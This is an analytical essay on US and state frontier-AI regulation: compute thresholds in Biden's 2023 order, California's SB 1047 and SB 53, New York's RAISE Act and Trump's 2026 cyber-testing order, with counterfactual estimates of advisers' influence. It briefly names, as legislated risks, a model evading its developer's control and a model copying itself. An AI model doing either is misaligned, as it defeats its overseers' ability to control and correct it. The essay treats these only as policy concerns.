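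By then the companies were discussing other measures. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that laboratories set common limits partly by *pretraining loss*, meaning how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Unlike a count of operations, loss takes better algorithms into account. Kaplan objected that it misses everything a model learns after pretraining.

### The threshold in state law

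California's legislature passed Wiener's bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. The catastrophic-risk community was openly involved, since the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. One of his reasons, similar to Hooker's, was that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

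Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had met Biden at the Fairmont, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had published a discussion of the order with Prabhakar. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others check those disclosures. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credited the group for new provisions in his next bill, SB 53. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) also describes the law as partly a product of the group's recommendations.

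Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the law's definition of a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The definition also counts later stages of training, but otherwise its wording matches Biden's order. The phrase can easily be traced from the order, which had been public for almost two years, through SB 1047 to SB 53.

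SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also includes the order's three main dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, serious cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. The order's language on loss of control had little practical effect, but loss of control is now part of a state law that companies have to follow.

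| Measure | What brings a developer or model under it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | More than 10^26 operations | Report to Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 operations, as a presumption of risk | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents |
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and a cost of at least $100 million | Safety testing and other precautions |
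| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; most duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | More than 10^26 operations; revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Cyber ability on classified tests | Early access for the government, if the company agrees |

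New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists an early version alongside SB 1047 and SB 53 among measures that depend on compute or cost. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say in *Trust but Verify* (2026) that SB 53 inspired New York's law and a later one in Illinois. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats the three laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, which are closer to the outside assessments Alstott wanted than anything in Biden's order.

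Kaplan's figures create a problem for these laws. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations doesn't count as one, however capable it is. Anthropic would still have its company-wide duties if even one of its models had passed the threshold.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Heim and Koessler had claimed much the same advantages for compute, so these criteria may make it hard to choose a different measure. The department stopped accepting public comments in June 2026, six months before Kaplan published his figures.

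Newsom has since moved toward stricter rules. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026) reports that he told state agencies to write safety regulations in September 2026, two years after his veto. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps toward mandatory standards.

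The documented link between the 2023 order and these laws is mostly the order's text. There seems to be no public record showing that Matheny, Alstott or Buchanan helped write SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The wider community's role is better documented, through the sponsors of SB 1047 and groups such as the Future of Life Institute that campaigned for it. *Trust but Verify* has 13 authors, including two from the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Heim and Koessler wrote their defense of thresholds, and two who have since joined Coefficient Giving. Cuéllar has moved to Anthropic. But the paper is about carrying out SB 53, which was already law, so these connections don't show who shaped the statute.

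### Trump's 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". It told the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop classified tests of how well AI models perform in cyber operations. The results would determine which systems were "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and Trump had called off a planned signing because he thought the draft was too burdensome.

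The order replaces the compute trigger with a measure of what a model can do, which Heim and Koessler had considered more accurate but harder to apply. This change avoids the problem Kaplan's figures revealed, since the order would still cover an efficient model with dangerous hacking abilities. But officials can't test a model until it exists, so they lose the early warning they got from Biden's requirement to report planned training. Secret tests also make it harder for developers to know whether the order applies to them. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, bet that officials were classifying the process to hide their failure to agree on anything better than the threshold of 10^26 operations.

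The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but sees a shift from AI safety toward security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also warns that voluntary access leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part. The new order's tests don't cover biological weapons or loss of control, though in a separate memorandum three days later Trump did ask that AI systems used for national security be "steerable, and controllable".

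It may be hard to decline in practice. Later in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Biden's order gave officials no comparable power to hold back a model, although export controls already existed when he signed it. Lawfare has called the resulting system de facto licensing, which is closer to what Altman and Muehlhauser proposed in 2023 than to what Biden adopted.

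The 2023 order's drafters have no documented role in Trump's order. Anthropic, where Buchanan and Chhabra now have roles, welcomed Trump's order, but that is little evidence of who wrote it. The evidence for an institutional link is stronger. In 2024, the AI Safety Institute signed agreements under which companies would give the government early access to their models. The institute, by then renamed as a center, was still working with those companies when Trump's officials decided they wanted such access too. The immediate reason for their decision was probably Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, which gave officials with no interest in Biden's order a reason to want to see such models first.

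## How much the earlier relationships mattered

Trump's officials took up frontier AI in 2026 without the people who had advised Biden. Whether Biden would have signed much the same order without those advisers depends on which part of their involvement one imagines removing.

If the seven specialists who joined the White House in 2021 and 2022 had never worked together there, and capable officials with no ties to CSET or RAND had held their posts in 2023, ChatGPT would still have come out, the companies would still have visited the White House, and researchers would still have published their papers on compute and dangerous models. Removing the whole catastrophic-risk community, including those papers and the people inside AI companies who helped write them, would have changed much more. Critics who credit the order to effective altruism sometimes seem to mean the influence of this whole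 community.

The outcome also divides into four questions: whether Biden would have signed any order, whether it would have required developers to report, whether it would have used a compute threshold near 10^26, and whether he would have signed it as early as October 2023.

### The case that the relationships were decisive

When ChatGPT made AI a priority for Biden, the White House already had officials who understood training compute and had built a major policy on it. Buchanan moved to the chief of staff's office in June 2023, and Rob Reich's *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) calls him "one of the chief architects" of the order. Reich, a Stanford political scientist, didn't join the AI Safety Institute until April 2024, so he was probably repeating what colleagues had told him, though he had worked with people who would have known.

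Buchanan's former colleagues, by then at RAND, had proposals ready. Matheny, who had hired Buchanan, told senators on 19 April 2023 how the government could use the Defense Production Act. On the same day, Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations founded by eBay's creator, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff members. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, from October 2023, reports that RAND confirmed the email. Alstott had asked the recipients to keep the plan off the public internet, and RAND explained that the plan wasn't final. He wrote it for Congress, and nobody can compare it with Section 4.2 without the text. Still, the email shows that a former White House official had written a detailed regulatory plan three months before the administration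 confirmed it was developing an order.

The drafters were also in a hurry. Biden signed the order 101 days after that confirmation, and even if the work began in June, officials had about five months to assign more than 100 tasks. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* reports that Biden was still asking his Cabinet over the summer how to classify the power of new models. An official who needs a legal basis, a threshold and a definition within weeks has good reason to call a trusted former colleague who has already thought about them.

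Open Philanthropy had hoped to help governments in roughly this way. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* uses the Nunn-Lugar Act of 1991 as an example of how much technology governance can achieve. Under that law the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, including more than 7,600 nuclear warheads by 2013. Foundation-funded researchers had studied the danger shortly before Congress acted. A donor can't cause an event like the Soviet collapse, but it can pay for people to be ready for one. ChatGPT's release gave the people Open Philanthropy had supported a similar opportunity.

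### The case that they were not

The political push came from Zients, Reed, Prabhakar and Biden, none of whom belonged to this network. The chip controls suggest how much their push mattered. Even with the national security adviser's support, Buchanan's group took from 2021 until October 2022 to get the controls issued. Two years later, Buchanan said at CSIS that when Zients cares about something, "the government does move much faster."

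Practice may explain part of the difference, since by 2023 the group knew how to take a policy through the agencies. The chip controls were also harder than asking a few AI developers for reports, because they cost American companies sales and needed help from allies. Even so, the specialists were in place for two years without producing anything like the order, and the administration wrote it within months once the president's senior staff wanted one.

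Some companies were also asking for oversight. Altman had requested licensing in May, and seven companies promised in July to test their models. Reich thinks getting those promises was "not a difficult negotiation". By his account, if the government tested a model, its developer could say the evaluation was independent, and might be better protected if something went wrong and people sued. Reich had no direct knowledge of the talks, but his explanation fits how quickly the companies agreed. An official who had never heard of CSET could have built the order's testing provisions from the July promises.

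That argument is weaker for the reporting duty, because a company that volunteers to test its models hasn't asked to be legally required to report its training plans. The companies also disagreed about regulation. Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners".

The network also failed to get much of what it wanted, including most of the binding rules that Alstott and Matheny had sought. Friends who controlled the text would presumably have kept more, although legal limits explain some of the losses. But a weakened proposal can still be the reason a provision exists, so these losses are stronger evidence that RAND did not control the order than that it did not influence it.

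### What happened in Brussels and London

European legislators also adopted a compute threshold, without Buchanan or Matheny on their staff. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer can try to show that its model is safe despite crossing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models based on criteria such as the number of users. According to Heim and Koessler, by July 2024 one developer had officially reported that its model, Inflection-2, was above the threshold, and outside estimates put GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra above it too.

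The EU had already used a threshold like this in its Digital Services Act, which puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Regulators often use a crude number to decide whom to examine, so lawyers with no interest in catastrophic risk could have seen the appeal of a threshold for AI.

The European example isn't independent, however. Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023, about six weeks after Biden signed the order, and some of the same researchers advised them. Two days after the signing, Pouget (2023) argued in *Biden’s AI Order Is Much-Needed Assurance for the EU* that the order showed the United States was an active partner in regulating advanced AI. The order may have made European governments less afraid of regulating alone. An early draft of a Chinese AI law also used training compute as one criterion for identifying "critical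 AI", but Heim and Koessler's source for it dates from 2024, when the Chinese drafters could have borrowed the idea from the United States or the EU.

The size of the European threshold is more informative, because it was a tenth of the American one even though both governments had access to much the same research. Heim and Koessler point out that the American threshold applied only to models beyond the existing frontier, while the European one also covered models already at it. A compute threshold may have been a fairly natural choice in 2023, but 10^26 wasn't the only reasonable number.

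Britain moved before the United States on testing. In spring 2023 its government promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute in late October, a few days before Vice President Harris announced the American one. A government clearly didn't need Biden's advisers to decide that it should test powerful models. The British institute was also better funded than the American one, which Congress never authorized. Reich recalled that the American institute ran on "couch change" from the Commerce Department's budget.

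But the catastrophic-risk community was at least as prominent in Britain. Politico's October article reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism and focused on long-term risks "largely dominate" the country's efforts on advanced AI. Paul Christiano advised the British taskforce before he joined the American institute. The British case is therefore not evidence of what a government would have done without the community. With different officials and laws, the British government created a well-funded testing body that relied on companies' cooperation, and it didn't compel them to report their training runs. The community's influence didn't automatically lead to a reporting duty, which in the United States also took a statute officials could use immediately and someone who thought of using it.

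### What happened in Congress

Congress had many of the same connections as the White House. Matheny and Alstott testified there, and dozens of congressional staff had received Alstott's plan. Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping majority leader Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Another fellow worked for Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed a licensing system with Josh Hawley. After hearing Alstott and other witnesses in September, Senator Mitt Romney said they had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

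Congress still passed nothing comparable to the order's reporting rules and produced mostly advice. A hearing document from the House Science Committee (2026) describes a bipartisan House report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations, many of which fit the Trump administration's plans for AI. The document also describes the National AI Initiative Act, which became law in January 2021 as part of a defense bill. That act directed federal agencies' work on AI, which is easier to agree on than new duties for companies.

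The comparison suggests that money, fellows and ready proposals are not enough to produce a rule. It is weak evidence about how much they mattered in the White House, because Congress had also failed to pass a privacy law with far broader support. A bill can fail at many points after staff have been persuaded. In the executive branch, a handful of officials could agree on a paragraph and a president could sign it, so the same advice had a much better chance of becoming policy.

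### The 2026 order as a comparison

Trump's order is the closest American comparison, although it came from an administration that wanted less regulation. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, concludes from it that sufficiently capable models force a government to respond "whatever the politics". Founders Pledge raises money for work on AI risk, so it has a reason to present government action as inevitable. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a government with little sympathy for Biden's advisers responded, but with a voluntary scheme and only after a model showed unusual hacking ability.

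The episode also showed how much access to a president can matter. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the investor David Sacks all spoke to Trump in May, between a Wednesday night and the Thursday morning when he postponed the signing. Lawfare called the abandoned text about as mild as a serious response to frontier AI could be, and blamed the lack of a reliable process for settling disagreements. Trump signed a version of the order twelve days after postponing it, so the calls may have helped delay and soften it but didn't prevent it.

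Biden's White House had a regular process, so one phone call was less likely to undo months of work. There, a specialist who attended the meetings and commented on drafts may have had more influence than a famous visitor. The more personal style of 2026 is therefore a risky guide to how much relationships mattered in 2023.

### Friends, expertise and drafts

Arguments about the network tend to combine officials' contacts at RAND, their understanding of the technology, and their access to written proposals. These three usually came together because the same institutions had trained, employed and introduced the people involved. The White House could have replaced some of the three more easily than others.

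Personal ties were probably the least necessary. Jacobin describes an "open-door policy" for effective altruist think tanks, but many others had access too, including company chiefs, unions, civil rights groups and Reed's old colleagues. RAND would have had a hearing under almost any president. Matheny also made his main proposals in public, so officials who had never met him could have read them.

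Personal ties do offer things that a public document can't. An official can ask a friend whether a number makes sense before showing it to another agency, and trust the friend not to leak the question. Former officials also know which legal powers an agency has. Such help could have saved the drafters several weeks, which would have mattered in a project that lasted only five months.

Technical knowledge inside the White House would have been harder to replace quickly. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that on complicated subjects such as chips it has "a huge value above replacement", meaning that an expert achieves much more than whoever would otherwise have the job. Buchanan has this kind of expertise himself, but some of his critics agree that it was scarce. Politico found that supporters and critics of Open Philanthropy both attributed its influence largely to Washington's shortage of technical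 staff. Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot said government offices would ideally have permanent experts and wouldn't need programs like Horizon.

Hiring more experts took time. Buchanan recalls that the administration probably hired more than a thousand people for AI work in 2023 and 2024. The White House had counted only 150 by April 2024, so he may have been using a broader definition. By either count, few of the new hires could have arrived early enough to help write the order.

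The government had other technical people, including Prabhakar. The Energy Department's laboratories use some of the world's fastest computers, and Buchanan names senior intelligence officials who understood what AI could do. These people could have explained the difference between a computer's speed and the total operations in a training run, but fewer of them had spent years thinking about how to base policy on training compute.

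Buchanan's recollections also suggest that this expertise was useful mainly in one area. After the group settled on chips, Matheny asked how many similar opportunities the government was missing and whether it could do the same for ten other things. They later did something similar for biology equipment, but Buchanan says he knows of nothing else on the same scale as chips. The group happened to understand the subject that became urgent in 2023, but it wasn't generally better at making policy than other officials.

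Written proposals fall somewhere in between. The drafters could draw on the July commitments for testing, and on the paper by Anderljung and colleagues for dangerous capabilities and the threshold. Government lawyers could have drafted a basic reporting duty. The hardest piece to replace was the plan Matheny had put together by April, which used the Defense Production Act to collect reports on clusters, training runs and finished models. Even if the government had used the published papers instead of RAND's proposals, it would still have relied on much the same research community.

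The gift to RAND recorded for October may have arrived earlier. Politico's October article dates a $10 million biosecurity grant to May 2023. If this was the same gift and Politico was right, RAND received the money while officials were still writing the order, but after Matheny had made his first proposals.

### What participants and critics have said

Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, published a rare attempt by a participant to say what would have happened without the foundation's work. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) listed the order among the policy events to which its grantees had contributed. He described the foundation's part in that year's developments, which also included a malaria vaccine and a Supreme Court decision on farm animals, as "sometimes modest". He thought that without its work to build the field, fewer people with AI experience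 would have been able to help and "policymakers would have been slower to act."

Berger had reasons both to overstate and to understate Open Philanthropy's influence. A foundation wants to show that its money achieved something, but by March 2024 Open Philanthropy was also facing accusations of undue influence. His claim is plausible partly because it is limited. He says the foundation sped up action and doesn't say that it caused the order. He is also referring to a field that Open Philanthropy had supported since 2015, which is much broader than a few friendships between RAND and the White House.

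Buchanan gives most of the credit to his superiors. He told ChinaTalk that Sullivan, Reed and Biden had protected the group's work "at every turn", and at CSIS he praised Sullivan and Biden for being willing to listen to "a bunch of tech folks". Both comments were largely about the chip controls. He thinks facts mostly won out over lobbying, although he accepts that money and corporate interests also affect policy. Former officials naturally like to think they won on the merits, but his account includes two conditions for success that a purely social explanation leaves out. The group had a technical argument, and someone senior was willing to hear it.

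RAND has described its part as ordinary advice. A spokesperson told Politico that RAND's rules prevent funders from influencing its findings, and DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes the same spokesperson as saying that RAND exists to do research and share it with policymakers. The article itself says RAND's work included "drafting the final documents". That looks like an exaggeration, because Senator Cruz, who had every reason to make the most of Politico's reporting, cited only "substantial" written drafts in his letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published.

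In remarks to Politico that Liberty Nation, a conservative site, repeated, an unnamed AI researcher distinguished between helping an administration write up its own priorities and being "the initial recommender for key provisions". The researcher thought the second made RAND an "influence operation". That label is loaded, since recommending policy is a think tank's normal work, but the distinction is useful. Matheny's April testimony makes it plausible that RAND was the initial recommender for using the Defense Production Act. It can't have been for the tests the companies had promised or the screening of synthetic DNA, which had other origins.

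Other critics thought the influence worked more gradually. A Washington researcher quoted in *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news report on the AI debate, said policymakers were being pushed to focus on existential risk by "sheer force of repetition", often with little evidence that the danger was likely. The researcher asked for anonymity to avoid losing funding, which makes the claim harder to check but also suggests how much the field depended on a few donors. If this account is right, tracing who sent which draft to whom misses part of the influence. By the summer of 2023, officials with no connection to RAND may have thought it normal to ask whether a model could copy itself.

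Blueprint co-author Suresh Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook" as former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt by placing people around Washington. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that this would lead to the wrong policies. Both wanted the government to focus on existing harms, so they were competing for officials' attention with the people they criticized. That gave them a reason to emphasize the network's power, while RAND had a reason to make its own role sound routine. None of these people, whether critics or supporters of the network, claimed that there would have been no order without it.

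### Four estimates

The percentages below are judgments, since nobody can calculate how history would have gone. They show where the evidence is strong more clearly than words such as "likely" would. They are for a scenario in which the earlier relationships didn't exist but the research was still published.

| Outcome without the relationships | Estimated chance | Confidence in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
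| Biden signs a broad executive order on AI | 95% | High |
| If so, it compels reports from developers | 60% | Low |
| If it compels reports, the trigger is between 10^25 and 10^27 operations | 75% | Moderate |
| Biden signs an order by the end of October 2023 | 80% | Moderate |

Biden would almost certainly have signed an executive order on AI without the earlier relationships. His senior staff wanted one, Congress wasn't going to act, and the White House already had a list of things to do from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which came out before ChatGPT. Most of the order's tasks had little to do with computing power or catastrophic risk. The main doubt is whether a different crisis might have taken up the president's time.

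Compulsory reporting is much harder to judge. Many people wanted the government to track large AI projects, and the Defense Production Act was a familiar tool. Biden also wanted to be able to say that companies would have to prove their systems were safe. But Britain relied on cooperation, as Trump later did, and the July commitments gave Biden an easy way to do the same. RAND's advice could have made the difference, though a single unpublished memo from another official proposing the same power could change this estimate considerably.

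Once officials had decided to collect reports before training was finished, they would probably have chosen compute, because there was little else to measure. The most obvious alternative was in the July commitments, which applied to models more powerful overall than any then available. That wording works for a promise, but a company facing a legal duty needs to know whether it applies. The drafters could have found 10^26 in published work, or picked it as the next round number above GPT-4. The chance of exactly 10^26 is perhaps one in two, given that the EU settled on a different figure. Multiplying the first three estimates gives the chance of an order with both compulsory reports and a threshold in the wider range:

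0.95 × 0.60 × 0.75 ≈ 0.43

The October date depended heavily on events abroad. Biden signed the order two days before the British summit and on the same day the G7 countries released a code of conduct for AI developers, which Buchanan says drew heavily on the American companies' commitments. The White House would have wanted something to announce that week regardless of who was advising it.

A deadline like that can change what goes into an order as well as when it appears. If officials had not had a reporting scheme at hand, they could still have met the deadline by telling the Commerce Department to propose one, as they did for cloud providers. Commerce never finished the cloud rule, but it could start asking developers for information within three months because the order itself contained a threshold, a list of questions and a deadline. Without those details, the department might not have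 collected any compulsory reports before Trump revoked the order.
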